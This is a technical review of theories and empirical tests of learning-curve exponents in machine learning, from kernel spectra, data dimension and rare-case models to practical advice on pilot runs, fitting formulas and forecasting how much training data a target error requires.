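Cui and colleagues also simulated support vector machines on noisy labels, using the best penalty at each n. The excess error first fell at the noiseless rate and then, with more data, switched to a larger exponent, α/(1 + α). With α = 1.65 and r = 0.39, b would rise from 0.39 to 0.62.

Noise makes the excess error fall faster because the labels of inputs close to the true boundary become nearly random, so a slightly misplaced boundary adds little excess error. Without noise, the classifier mislabels every input between the learned boundary and the true one, and the excess error is proportional to the angle between them. With noise, it is proportional to the square of that angle, which doubles the exponent for the ridge classifier. The total error is still higher than without noise, and a pilot that ends before the switch will understate how fast the excess error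 will fall later.

### The test on real images

To test the formulas, Cui and colleagues made two-class problems from three standard collections of small images. They used 10,000 photographs from CIFAR-10 (animals against means of transport), 14,000 pictures from Fashion-MNIST (T-shirts against coats) and 14,702 handwritten digits from MNIST (eights against ones). They used an RBF kernel, in which the similarity of two images falls as the distance between them grows, for all three problems, and also tried a polynomial kernel of degree 5 for CIFAR-10.

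They first computed the similarity of every pair of images, which gives the feature variances. They trained a maximum-margin classifier to label the whole dataset correctly and used its weights as the target weights θ_k. For each k, they calculated how much of the total variance and how much of the target's variance came from features beyond k. Under the theory, these quantities should fall as k^(1−α) and k^(−2αr), so they estimated α and r from the slopes of the straight stretches on log-log axes. Other ways of fitting the target weights made little difference to r.

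| Images and kernel | α | r | b, maximum margin | Data multiplier | b, ridge | Data multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, polynomial | 1.51 | 0.07 | 0.095 | about 1,500 | 0.086 | about 3,000 |
| CIFAR-10, RBF | 1.005 | 0.07 | 0.067 | about 31,000 | 0.063 | about 60,000 |
| Fashion-MNIST, RBF | 1.72 | 0.23 | 0.28 | about 12 | 0.22 | about 23 |
| MNIST, RBF | 1.65 | 0.39 | 0.39 | about 6 | 0.28 | about 12 |

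Finally, they trained both classifiers on random subsets of each dataset, with 50 subsets at each size, and plotted the measured errors against lines with the predicted slopes. They described the agreement as very good overall but did not report fitted slopes. The theory captures the large differences between datasets. Halving the error takes about 6 times the data on MNIST and about 1,500 times on CIFAR-10 with the polynomial kernel. Smaller differences are harder to test because, on CIFAR-10, the predicted lines for maximum margin and ridge separate by only about 4% over a hundredfold increase in data.

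The data multipliers for hard tasks are also very sensitive to r. An r of 0.07, rounded to two decimals, could be anything from 0.065 to 0.075, so with α = 1.51 the maximum-margin multiplier ranges from about 2,300 down to 900. For CIFAR-10 with the RBF kernel, the main text of the 2022 paper gives α = 1.005 and r = 0.07, but its appendix gives α = 1.16 and r = 0.10. The appendix values raise b from 0.067 to 0.104 and cut the multiplier from about 31,000 to about 800. The appendix values for MNIST (α = 1.5 and r = 0.5) also differ from those in the main text, but they only change the multiplier from about 6 to 5.

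The choice of formula can matter as much as the values of α and r. On Fashion-MNIST with a polynomial kernel, Cui and colleagues measured α = 1.28 and r = 0.28, for which the noiseless maximum-margin formula gives b = 0.26. But the measured curve followed the noisy rate, with b = 0.56, so the data multiplier was between 3 and 4 instead of about 14. On MNIST, the curve moved from the noiseless rate to the noisy one as n grew. A forecaster cannot tell in advance which rate will apply from the procedure for measuring α and r.

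Estimating r required the labels of the whole dataset, so this test was not a forecast in the usual sense. A forecaster deciding whether to buy more labels would have to estimate r from the pilot and assume that the same power law continues into features that the pilot is too small to resolve. Cui and colleagues also tested on the whole dataset, including the training images. A classifier trained on half of the images was therefore trained on half of the test set, so its measured error is roughly half its error on new images. This makes the curve too steep at its right-hand end.

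The derivation is not a complete proof. Earlier work had proved the equations for the angle when the number of features grows in proportion to the number of examples. Cui and colleagues apply them to infinitely many features and conjecture that they still hold, partly because the results of a similar step in kernel regression were later proved. They also inferred the balance behind the maximum-margin rate from a consistency argument and checked it numerically. They acknowledge in the 2023 version that the features are not Gaussian for many kernels and data distributions, though they argue that the rates can hold more widely. All the results are for two classes, far fewer than the tokens in a language model's vocabulary.

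### When the network learns its features

A kernel's features are fixed before training, but most neural networks change their features as they learn. In *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws*, Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan (2025) built a solvable model of this effect. Their model is a two-layer linear network that starts with a kernel's features and can strengthen or weaken them during training. It minimises squared loss and uses fresh examples at every step, so the number of steps t also measures the amount of data used.

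If the features stay fixed and the network is large, a feature with variance k^(−α) takes about k^α steps to learn. After t steps, the network has learned about t^(1/α) features, and the loss from the rest is about t^(−2r). When r is above 1/2, feature learning can reduce the loss by a constant factor but doesn't change this exponent. When r is below 1/2, feature learning raises the exponent from 2r to 4r/(1 + 2r), nearly doubling it for the hardest tasks.

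Below r = 1/2, no finite set of weights on the original features can match the target, so the network keeps strengthening its features throughout training. This speeds up the learning of the weak features that remain, which produces the improvement. If the loss falls as t^(−χ), the network has learned about t^((2−χ)/α) features by step t, compared with t^(1/α) when features are fixed. The remaining loss is then about t^(−2r(2−χ)). The two exponents must match, so χ = 2r(2 − χ), which gives χ = 4r/(1 + 2r).

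Bordelon and colleagues argue that r below 1/2 is the more realistic case, and nearly all the values that Cui and colleagues measured on images are below it. Bordelon and colleagues tested the prediction by training convolutional networks, a standard design for images, on versions of MNIST and CIFAR-10 enlarged enough to avoid repeating images. For MNIST, the predicted exponent rose from 2r = 0.30 to 0.46, and the data multiplier fell from about 10 to 4.5. For CIFAR, the predicted exponent rose from 2r = 0.075 to 0.14, and the multiplier fell from about 10,000 to about 140. The MNIST networks followed the new prediction well. The CIFAR networks followed it at first but later improved faster than predicted. For the CIFAR networks, a forecast from fixed features would therefore have been far too pessimistic, and the corrected forecast was still somewhat pessimistic.

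These exponents describe squared loss over a single pass through fresh data, whereas the rates for kernel classifiers describe misclassification error after training to completion on n examples, so the two are not interchangeable. The model also leaves out cross-entropy loss and the different training algorithms that most modern networks use. Feature learning does not change the model's exponent for network size, so a network that is too small still reaches a floor. The model does predict that if one network design has a larger exponent than another when both have fixed features, it should still have the larger exponent when both learn features. This may be useful even when the exponents are inaccurate, because kernel calculations that take little compute could then help to choose between designs, though Bordelon and colleagues say that this needs more testing.

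Evidence from language models also suggests that training moves from strong features to weak ones. *Spectral Reach* (Nikolaou, Scheunemann and colleagues, 2026) uses the neural tangent kernel, which describes how a network's outputs respond to small changes in its parameters and itself changes during training. The paper introduces a measure of which directions of this kernel are currently reducing the loss, and computing it takes little compute. The measure is near 1 when the strongest directions account for most of the reduction in loss and near 0 when weak ones do. It fell during training in language models with the Llama 2 design trained on short stories, and in models that predicted the next pixel of an image. It fell further in larger models, which also reached lower losses.

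Nikolaou and colleagues also compared networks that could change their features with networks whose features were frozen. As learning reached weaker directions, the gradients used to update the parameters grew in the networks with changeable features, and these networks kept improving while the frozen ones stalled. This fits the account of Bordelon and colleagues, in which stronger features speed up the learning of weak ones. But the measure gives only an average position among the kernel's directions, not α or r, so it can't give us b for a language model.

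## Deriving the exponent from data dimension and from rare cases

The kernel formulas take the capacity α and the source r as given, and do not explain why photographs of animals have a much smaller r than handwritten digits. Two other explanations of small exponents start from the data. The first is that the inputs vary in so many ways that training examples lie far apart. The second is that much of the data consists of rare cases, most of which are missing from any training set of practical size.

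### The spacing of examples

Inputs usually vary in far fewer ways than they have coordinates. A photograph of a cup may contain a million pixel values, but if only the camera's distance and two viewing angles change between shots, three numbers determine every pixel value. All such photographs lie on a three-dimensional surface, or manifold, inside the space of possible images. The intrinsic dimension of the inputs, d, is the number of independent ways they vary.

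If n examples are spread evenly over the surface, a new input lies about n^(−1/d) from its nearest example. Halving that distance takes 2^d times as many examples, which is 8 for the cup but about a million when d is 20. If the correct output changes smoothly along the surface, the error depends on the distance, so it falls as a power of n, with an exponent proportional to 1/d.

*A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2020) derives the constant for model size, assuming unlimited data. It treats a network with N parameters as cutting the surface into about N small cubes, each with side N^(−1/d), and fitting a simple function inside each one. If that function is constant, its error on a smooth target is proportional to the side length, so the squared loss falls as N^(−2/d). Networks of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive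 ones unchanged, can do better because they fit a linear function in each cube. The error is then proportional to the square of the side length, so the squared loss falls as N^(−4/d). Cross-entropy loss has the same exponent because its excess grows as the square of small errors in the predicted probabilities.

The 4 therefore depends on the type of unit and on the loss. It also requires a generic target, meaning one that depends on all d directions and has no simplifying structure. The loss can fall faster for a simpler target, so 4/d is a lower limit on the exponent.

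In *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021), Bahri, Dyer and colleagues applied the same reasoning to the amount of data. They proved that if a network fits every training example, and neither the network nor the target changes too abruptly, the loss falls at least as fast as n^(−1/d). They then argued, without a proof, that the loss typically falls much faster. The loss is at its minimum on the training examples, so near them it grows as the square of the distance or a higher power, and as the fourth power if the network is a good piecewise-linear fit. The fourth power gives b = 4/d and a data multiplier of 2^(d/4). With d = 20, the multiplier is 32 by this estimate, while the proved rate guarantees only that it is at most about a million.

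### When the network is the limit

The estimate b = 4/d assumes a network with far more parameters than training examples. Bahri and colleagues call this the resolution-limited regime, because the spacing of the examples limits how finely the network can resolve the surface. In the opposite case, which they call variance-limited, a network of fixed size trains on far more examples than it has parameters. Chance differences between training sets then keep the loss above the network's floor by an amount that shrinks as 1/n regardless of the data's dimension, as in Amari and Murata's formula.

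Bahri and colleagues confirmed the 1/n rate with networks of about 1,000 parameters, using several datasets, network designs and losses. A value of b close to 1 may therefore be weak evidence about the task. In a pilot with a small fixed network, it can mean that the network is nearly as good as it will get and that the curve is about to flatten. The exponent from such a pilot is not a sound basis for forecasting a larger network's loss.

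### Testing the dimension theory

The theory fits artificial data best. Sharma and Kaplan generated labels with a randomly initialised "teacher" network that used between 2 and 19 input features, then trained "student" networks of many sizes to imitate it. They estimated d from the activations in each student's last hidden layer, and the model-size exponent was close to 4/d. Bahri and colleagues found the same for data exponents.

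A more demanding test used teachers whose output was the sum of two or three separate functions. If one function depends on three inputs and another on six, the data have about nine dimensions, and the theory's simplest formula would use all of them. But a student can learn the two functions in separate parts of its network, so the theory predicts that only the larger dimension, six, determines the exponent. Sharma and Kaplan measured exponents that matched the dimension of the largest component rather than the total.

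The evidence from photographs is mixed. Sharma and Kaplan found that the model-size exponent matched 4/d quite well for small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, and that misclassification error fell at about the same rate as loss. The power laws were less clean on three other image collections. Bahri and colleagues plotted data exponents against dimension for standard image sets and described the relationship as "less clear" than in teacher-student experiments.

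Bahri and colleagues also merged the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 into fewer, broader ones, which changed the error but not the data exponent. When they added random noise to CIFAR-10 images, the exponent changed a lot. These results fit a theory in which the exponent comes from the inputs. They fit less easily with the kernel formulas, where b also depends on r and therefore on how the labels divide the images.

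Language is the hardest case. The loss of GPT-type models falls with model size at an exponent of about 0.076, which would correspond to d = 53. Sharma and Kaplan measured a dimension of at least 90 in the smallest GPT-2 model. The exponent of 0.076 satisfies the inequality, but so would any exponent above 4/90, or about 0.044. When they took all the activations from a single passage of 1,024 tokens, they measured a dimension of about 7, which would imply an exponent of 0.57. They concluded that a single number may not describe the surface well, because its dimension seems to depend on the scale at which it is measured.

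Measurements of d are unreliable when d is this large. The usual method compares each point's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. The median ratio of the two distances is 2^(1/d), which is 1.41 in two dimensions, 1.035 in twenty and 1.008 in ninety, so in high dimensions the two distances barely differ. Sharma and Kaplan found the method fairly accurate up to d of about 20 and usually too low above that. The data multiplier doubles with every four dimensions. Estimating d as 20 when it is really 24 therefore halves the forecast data requirement, and an error of 20 dimensions changes it by a factor of 32.

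### Learning by memory alone

The second explanation, from rare cases, does not depend on smoothness. *Learning Curve Theory* (Hutter, 2021) conjectured that exponents below 1/2 require data of unbounded complexity. Its model is about as simple as a classifier can be. There are infinitely many distinct cases, each with a fixed label. The learner memorises the cases in its training set, so it classifies those correctly and gets every other case wrong.

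If case k turns up with probability p_k, the learner gets the next example wrong because of case k with probability p_k(1 − p_k)^n: the case has to come up now and to have been absent from all n training examples. The expected error is the sum of this expression over all cases. Suppose that p_k is proportional to k^(−(1+s)), where a smaller s means a longer tail of rare cases. The exponent then follows in three steps:

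1. Cases much more common than 1/n have almost certainly appeared, and cases much rarer have almost certainly not. Setting k^(−(1+s)) equal to 1/n puts the border at about k = n^(1/(1+s)).
2. The total probability of all cases beyond any point k is proportional to k^(−s).
3. Putting the border into this total gives an error proportional to n^(−s/(1+s)), so b = s/(1+s).

With s = 1, the tenth case is a hundred times rarer than the first, and b is 0.5. Hutter's formula, which includes the constant, gives an error of about 0.9% after 10,000 examples, and four times the data halves it. With s = 0.1, b drops to 0.09. The error after 10,000 examples is then about 51%, and reducing it to 25% takes about 20 million examples, or 2,048 times as many. The error falls more slowly because many more cases matter, not because any individual case is harder to learn.

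The curve is different for other distributions. If a finite number of cases are all equally common, the error falls exponentially with n. If the probabilities fall exponentially with k, the error falls as 1/n. An exponent below 1/2 requires a tail with s below 1. Label noise adds a floor to the error and a separate term for estimating each label, but Hutter found that it doesn't change the exponent from the tail.

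Hutter tried the model on the first 20,469 words of a book, imagining a task in which each distinct word has a label to memorise. A power law fitted the early part of the resulting curve reasonably well. Later, the error fell faster than the fit because the text has a limited number of distinct words and the learner was running out of new ones.

Hutter calls the model "totally unrealistic" as a description of deep learning, mainly because it cannot generalise. A network that has seen a thousand breeds of dog will probably recognise a new breed as a dog, but the memoriser has to learn each breed separately. Hutter leaves open whether the formula holds for learners that generalise.

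### From cases to skills

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, replace memorised cases with skills. They suppose that predicting text requires many separate abilities, which they call quanta, such as recalling a particular fact or continuing a numbered list. They also assume that each skill is either learned or not, that networks learn the most frequently needed skills first, and that the kth skill is needed with frequency proportional to k^(−(1+s)). If a network needs some fixed number of relevant examples to learn a skill, the same argument again gives b = s/(1+s). Because a skill can cover inputs the network has never seen, this version allows for generalisation.

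The model also implies a scaling law for network size. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, a network with N parameters has room for a number of skills proportional to N, and its excess loss falls as N^(−s). This exponent, s, is always larger than the exponent for data.

To test whether networks can behave this way, Michaud and colleagues built a task with 500 subtasks. Each input specified one subtask and included 100 random bits, and the network had to predict whether the sum of three of those bits was odd or even. Each subtask used a different set of three bits. The subtask frequencies followed a power law with s = 0.4. The networks learned individual subtasks abruptly, roughly in order of frequency, and the average loss fell smoothly as a power law.

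However, the theory predicted the slopes poorly. Over a single pass through fresh data, the measured exponent was 0.45 rather than the predicted 0.29, which lowers the data multiplier from about 11 to about 5. Rare subtasks took fewer steps to learn than their frequency implied. With repeated passes over a fixed training set, the data exponent was also well above the prediction when s was small, apparently because training stopped before the networks had learned all the subtasks they could. These are large errors for a task designed to satisfy the theory's assumptions, and small values of s are the ones that matter for language.

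*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) also reports, more generally, that the quantization model predicts the exponent for model size well but usually underestimates the exponent for training steps. The paper's alternative "Domino" model makes the two exponents equal, which would give 0.4 for the subtask experiment, closer to the measured value. But it predicts no improvement when s is zero, although real networks do improve in that case.

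Michaud and colleagues looked for the skills in a language model. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted confidently and correctly, and calculated how small changes to the model's parameters would affect the loss on each token. They grouped tokens with similar effects, on the assumption that the model uses the same mechanism to predict them. Many groups had a recognizable pattern, such as continuing a sequence of numbers. If the groups are skills, their sizes should follow the power law.

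Pythia's loss fell with model size at an exponent of 0.083, so the sizes should have fallen with a slope of −1.08. Michaud and colleagues measured a slope of −1.24, with an uncertainty of 0.2 or more. They describe the two slopes as compatible, which is true, but the uncertainty is too wide for this to be strong evidence. A slope of −1.08 corresponds to a data multiplier of about 8,500, and a slope of −1.24 to about 36. Even an uncertainty of 0.2 around the measured slope allows multipliers from 10 to tens of millions. When they ran the same procedure on the artificial subtasks, where the true slope was −1.4, it returned about −1.1.

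They also acknowledge that they assume skills are discrete. On most tokens, the loss fell gradually over several model sizes. This could mean that most predictions draw on many skills at once, or that learning is smooth and discrete skills don't exist.

### One model with both regimes

Hutter and Michaud et al. both assume that the frequencies follow a power law. Brill (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution*, tries to derive the power law from percolation theory, the mathematics of how randomly placed links form clusters. Brill represents every possible input as a point on a high-dimensional grid and links two neighbouring points if the same rule gives the right answer for both. Brill treats these links as random, and each cluster of linked points is a subtask with its own rule.

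Below a critical density of links, the grid breaks up into many separate clusters, and near that density their sizes follow a power law, as the rare-case explanation requires. Above it, one giant cluster dominates and the data form a single surface, as in the dimension theory. For grids with six or more dimensions, percolation theory shows that at the critical density s is 1 and each large cluster has an intrinsic dimension of 4.

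At the critical density, a learner's error comes from clusters it has not seen and from clusters it has seen but modelled only coarsely. The error from unseen clusters falls as n^(−s/(1+s)), which is n^(−0.5). The error from coarse modelling falls as n^(−4/4), or 1/n, for a piecewise-linear learner such as a ReLU network. The error from unseen clusters falls more slowly and dominates when n is large, so b should be 0.5. Well above the critical density, the giant cluster's dimension rises towards that of the whole grid, and b can become very small.

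Brill compares the predicted exponent of 0.5 with the results of Chinchilla, a 2022 study by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues that fitted the loss of language models as a function of their size and training data. It reported a data exponent of 0.28, and a later reanalysis by Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues gave 0.37. The corresponding data multipliers are about 12 and 6.5, compared with 4 in theory. Brill takes the gap as a sign that language models could still learn more efficiently from data. The theory could equally be wrong about language, and a forecaster has no reason to use 0.5 instead of a measured value.

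Brill generated data by simulating clusters at the critical density, and the learning curves matched the predictions well over 50 random repetitions. But the learner was a form of nearest-neighbour regression that received the layout of every cluster and the cluster membership of each example. The experiments therefore check the algebra, but they do not show that neural networks find such clusters or that real data contain them.

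### Telling the explanations apart

Each mechanism produces power laws when researchers build it into artificial data, so the dispute is about which of them natural data contain. The slope of a learning curve cannot decide it, because for any slope below 1 there is a dimension that gives it and also a tail:

| Data exponent b | Data multiplier | Dimension d, if b = 4/d | Tail s, if b = s/(1+s) |
|---|---|---|---|
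| 0.5 | 4 | 8 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 32 | 20 | 0.25 |
| 0.09 | 2,048 | 44 | 0.1 |
| 0.044 | about 6 million | 90 | 0.047 |

*Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* lists four mechanisms behind such curves: rare cases, kernel spectra, dimension, and a hierarchy of rules in which large patterns consist of smaller ones. It rederives Hutter's formula and notes that earlier work on debugging, assembly and repair had reached the same exponent. From this it concludes that the shape of a curve mainly reflects the learner's environment, and that telling the mechanisms apart from empirical data is "practically impossible". The second conclusion is right if the only data are points on one curve. The shared formula is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the derivations all assume that a learner masters situations one at a time. The paper acknowledges that its model leaves out generalisation.

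Other measurements can, in principle, distinguish between the explanations. The most direct test is to compare the exponents for data and model size. In the dimension theory, more examples and more parameters both divide the same surface more finely, so the two exponents should be equal. In the quantization model, the factor by which data must grow to halve the excess loss should be exactly twice the factor for parameters.

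The comparison has so far given contradictory results. Sharma and Kaplan describe the data exponents in two earlier studies, one of them by Jonathan Rosenfeld and colleagues, as slightly larger than the model-size exponents in almost all cases. Michaud and colleagues find that the data exponent is smaller in most of Rosenfeld's results, as their model predicts, but they consider the evidence across studies too messy to decide. The Chinchilla results are also mixed. The original fit gave a model-size exponent of 0.34, for which the quantization model predicts a data exponent of 0.25, fairly close to the reported 0.28. The reanalysis gave 0.35 for model size and 0.37 for data, each with an uncertainty of 0.02, which favours equal exponents and is far from the 0.26 that the quantization model predicts. The test has little power for exponents as small as Pythia's, because the two predictions,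 0.083 and 0.077, are so close.

A more informative test would change the data by making the rare kinds of input as common as the others while keeping the inputs themselves the same. The rare-case explanation predicts that the curve would become much steeper, while the dimension theory predicts roughly the same slope as before. Merging classes in CIFAR-100 does not provide this test, because it changed neither the surface the images lie on nor the frequency of any kind of image.

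The explanations can also imply different error curves beyond the pilot. If the list of cases is finite, the error eventually falls faster than the power law, as it did with Hutter's book. For surfaces, Sharma and Kaplan raise the opposite possibility. The data may be thin in some directions, like a pancake, so that the extra dimensions affect the error only once the network resolves very fine detail. The effective dimension would then rise and the curve would flatten, even though the pilot gave a straight line.

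## Running a pilot, fitting the curve and estimating the data needed

None of these derivations gives b precisely enough to decide how much data to collect, so forecasters measure it with a pilot. Choices made in running the pilot and fitting the curve can change the forecast severalfold, often without making the fit look worse.

### The pilot runs

The procedure Hestness and colleagues used in 2017 is still a good template. They shuffled a large training set so that any sample would contain about the same mix of examples, then drew samples that roughly doubled in size (0.1% of the data, 0.2%, 0.4% and so on) over two or three orders of magnitude. If some classes are rare, a small random sample can miss them. Rosenfeld and colleagues therefore took the same fraction of every image class and stopped shrinking the samples before any class disappeared (*A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization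 Error Across Scales*, 2019).

All the runs share one test set, which must be large and must not overlap with any training sample. With 10,000 test examples and a true error of 25%, the measured error typically differs from the true error by about 0.4 percentage points through chance. The training set size n should include only the data the model uses. For example, some of Hestness and colleagues' language models cut long passages at a maximum length, so the text beyond that point did not count.

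The next step is to retune the model's size and the optimiser's settings for each sample. Hestness and colleagues searched for the best network on the smallest sample, scaled it up to get candidates for the next sample, and so on, usually searching over learning rates and batch sizes too. In German-to-English translation, the error of a network fixed at 17 million parameters followed a power law with a floor and an exponent of 0.36. The exponent was 0.30 for a network fixed at 48 million parameters, but only 0.128 when they used the best network for each sample. The data multipliers for these three exponents are about 7, 10 and 225. The fixed networks' curves fell quickly towards floors set by their size, so a forecaster should use a fixed network in the pilot only if the final project will use the same one.

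Retuning at every size takes a lot of computing time. Hestness and colleagues used about 50 years of GPU time across all their experiments. Rosenfeld and colleagues avoided the search by keeping settings such as the learning rate the same at every size. But as with a fixed ridge penalty, a setting that works well at one end of the curve can work badly at the other. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, trained language models with 12 million to 1 billion parameters and found that the best learning rate for the smallest was four times the best rate for the largest. Their fitted scaling laws changed dramatically when they used one rate throughout instead of tuning it at each size.

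*Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register* (2026) reduced computation on its survey data by tuning the model once at each training set size and using those settings for 30 random samples of that size. With population registers, it used 30 samples at most sizes but only one at 2 million and 3 million, where repeats would have taken the most computation. Concentrating repeats at the smaller sizes is sensible because results usually vary more between small samples. However, samples nearly as large as the whole pool share most of their examples, so the spread between their results understates how much results from independent datasets would differ. Neural networks also need repeats with different random seeds, which change the starting weights and the order of the examples.

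Finally, the forecaster drops sizes at which the model is still close to guessing. This may not be enough, because the error can fall quickly for a while before it settles into a power law. Alabdulmohsin, Neyshabur and Zhai (2022) showed this in *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision*, using an artificial two-class problem. They flipped 20% of the labels, so they knew the floor exactly. A power law with a floor gave the right curve only if they left out both the guessing stage and the transition after it. The forecaster can find the cut-off by removing the smallest sizes one at a time and refitting until b stops drifting.

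### Which sizes matter most

If the floor is known, fitting the curve is a linear regression of the log of the excess error on log n. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) uses this to calculate how a measurement error at one size affects the forecast. The forecast is a weighted sum of the measured values, and the weight of each size depends on how far it lies from the middle of the pilot and how far the forecast extends.

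Suppose a pilot uses five training-set sizes, doubling from 1,000 to 16,000 examples, to forecast the excess error at 160,000. If the excess error measured at 16,000 is 1% too high, the forecast is about 1.3% too high. If the measurement at 1,000 is 1% too high, the forecast is about 0.9% too low. The same mistake at 4,000 changes the forecast by only 0.2%. Repeated runs are therefore most useful at the smallest and largest sizes, although runs at the largest size take the most compute.

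Widening the pilot's range of sizes helps more. If each measured excess has an independent random error of 2%, the forecast from those five sizes has a random error of about 3.5%. With eleven sizes, doubling from 1,000 to about 1 million, the random error is about 1.7% for a forecast that again extends ten times beyond the largest size. These figures are too low for real projects, because the floor is usually unknown and, as Zhao and Ren point out, estimating it adds an uncertainty tied to the estimates of A and b.

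### Choosing a formula

The pure power law, A n^(−b), has only two parameters, but it assumes that the error follows a power law from the start and approaches zero as n grows. The standard formula adds the error floor, E, as a third parameter. For very small n, both formulas wrongly predict errors worse than guessing.

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues designed a formula, M4, that also covers the start of the curve:

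(error − E) / (G − error)^c = A n^(−b)

G is the error from random guessing, calculated from the task, and E, A, b and c are the four parameters to fit. When c is 0, the formula is the ordinary power law with a floor. When c is above 0, the left side becomes very large as the error approaches G, so the curve falls gradually from G at first. With more data, G − error becomes nearly constant and the excess over E again falls as n^(−b). The fit can therefore include points from this transition, but determining four parameters also takes more points.

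Rosenfeld and colleagues' formula covers data and model size together. For a network with N parameters, they first add up the effects of limited data, limited size and an irreducible part:

u = A n^(−b) + B N^(−β) + C

The error is then G u / √(u² + h²), where G is the error from guessing and h sets how small u must be before the network does clearly better than that. When u is large, the error is close to G. When u is small, the error is close to G u / h, so it falls as a power law towards a floor. If the network size N is fixed, that floor includes the term B N^(−β). This formula suits projects in which the network will grow with the data, but fitting it requires training networks of several sizes, each on several amounts of data.

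On ImageNet, Rosenfeld and colleagues fitted this formula to networks with at most a sixteenth of the full number of parameters, trained on at most an eighth of the images, and predicted the error for all larger combinations of network and dataset size. The average relative difference from the measured error was 4.5%, with a standard deviation of 4.7%. On WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, the average was 0.5% and the standard deviation 1.7%. The standard deviations are the better guide because overestimates and underestimates partly cancel in the averages. These are good results for forecasts over an eightfold increase in data. The formula did badly when most of the pilot runs had error near guessing level, or when there were fewer runs than parameters in the formula.

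The fitting method also matters. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues minimised squared differences between logarithms, so that a 5% miss counts the same at every size. Li and colleagues advise against taking logarithms of a power law and fitting a linear regression, because this exaggerates errors in small values. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, report informally that fitting the logarithm of the loss gave better extrapolations than fitting the loss itself. This advice conflicts less than it seems to, because it depends on which quantity goes into the logarithm. If the error is 6% and the floor is 5%, a measurement mistake of 0.3 points is 5% of the total error but 30% of the excess above the floor. Comparing logarithms of the total error is therefore safer near the floor.

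### A good fit can give a bad forecast

The usual choice of b is the value that fits the pilot best. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues found a clear case in which this failed. They trained a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, on a private Google collection of 300 million images. They measured its error on ImageNet after showing it ten labelled images of each class. They fitted the power law with a floor to results from up to 500 million training examples and tested it on results from 1 to 2 billion.

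Exponents from 0.24 to 0.40 fitted the first part of the curve almost equally well when A and E were adjusted to match, because over a limited range a steep fall towards a high floor looks much like a slow fall towards a low one. The best fit had an exponent of 0.24, but 0.40 gave the most accurate predictions. The data multiplier is about 18 for an exponent of 0.24 and 6 for 0.40. The larger exponent does not necessarily mean a lower error in the long run, because it comes with a higher floor.

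The examples in this experiment included repeated views of the same images, so the curve is not strictly a learning curve. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues argue that repeated images act like fresh ones until the network's performance peaks. Even if that is only roughly true, choosing b is the same problem for a curve measured with fresh data.

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues recommend fitting each formula to the smaller training sets and judging it by its extrapolation error on the largest. They did this on 92 tasks. M4 gave the best predictions on more than 70% of the 72 image tasks. On five translation tasks, its typical relative error in the loss was 1% to 3%, compared with 1% to 6% for the power law with a floor and 17% to 26% for the pure power law. In language modelling, M4 and the power law with a floor were about equally accurate, probably because those pilots were already within the power-law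 region. On a set of harder language tasks with noisy curves, M4 tied for first with an older formula, and adding a floor to the pure power law did not help.

These tests are strong evidence against leaving out the floor, but most extended the curve by only a factor of two, so they do not show that M4 would predict best over a factor of a hundred. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends the law that best predicts held-out runs at the scale where people will make decisions. Few projects can meet that standard, since anyone who could train at that scale would not need the forecast. It is more realistic to hold out sizes several times larger than those in the fit, and then refit to all the sizes before making the final forecast. Even this is uncommon. Li and colleagues surveyed 51 papers on scaling laws and found that most reported no meaningful validation.

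Mlodozeniec and Frei show that the problem remains even when the fit is nearly perfect. They fitted the five-parameter Chinchilla formula, which has a floor and separate terms for data and model size, to four published sets of language-model runs. The standard method starts a search from many combinations of parameter values and returns the best fit it finds. They then looked for other fits at least as good as that one and extended them all to 300 times the largest computing budget in the runs. The fits disagreed by factors of 14 to 146 about how much computing a given loss would require.

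Some of this disagreement came from poor searching, since the standard fits missed the best possible score by 2% to 180%. But on artificial data, two fits that were both within 1% of the best score still disagreed by a factor of 75. Mlodozeniec and Frei therefore recommend reporting the range of forecasts from all near-best fits. Their algorithm divides the possible parameter values into boxes, calculates a limit on how well any values in a box could fit, and discards only boxes that cannot contain a near-best fit, so it is guaranteed to miss none. For a three-parameter formula, such as the power law with a floor, each end of the range took less than a minute to calculate. The range does not account for differences between seeds or samples, so the real uncertainty can be wider.

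### Two curves through the same pilot

A worked example shows how two nearly identical fits can lead to very different budgets. Suppose that a pilot covers 1,000 to 16,000 examples, and that two curves fit it:

- Without a floor, the error is 2n^(−0.25).
- With a floor of 5%, the error is 0.05 + 2.684n^(−0.3145).

Both curves give an error of 35.6% at 1,000 examples and 17.8% at 16,000. They differ most near the middle. At 4,000 examples, the first gives 25.15% and the second 24.77%. With 10,000 test examples, this difference of 0.4 points is no larger than the typical chance error in a single measurement. But the amounts of data they call for are very different:

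| Target error | Examples needed without a floor | Examples needed with a 5% floor |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 160,000 | about 316,000 |
| 6% | 1.2 million | about 53 million |
| 5% | 2.6 million | no amount is enough |

For a target error of 10%, the curves' estimates of the data needed differ by a factor of two, which many projects could tolerate. For 6%, they differ by a factor of more than 40. The pilot is therefore enough to set a rough data budget for the 10% target, but it gives almost no guidance for the 6% target.

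The most useful next step would be a larger run. At 64,000 examples, the first curve predicts 12.6% error and the second 13.3%. The gap is now about twice the typical chance error, so a few repeated runs and a larger test set would probably show which curve is closer. The larger run would need four times as many labels as the pilot, but far fewer than either budget for reaching 6%.

### Why asking for an amount of data magnifies errors

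A forecaster who wants to know how much data a target requires has to solve the formula for n:

n = (A / (target − E))^(1/b)

The power 1/b magnifies any mistake in A or in the permitted excess, target − E. If the estimate of A is 5% too high, the estimate of n will be about 10% too high when b is 0.5, 22% when b is 0.25, 63% when b is 0.1 and 100% when b is 0.07.

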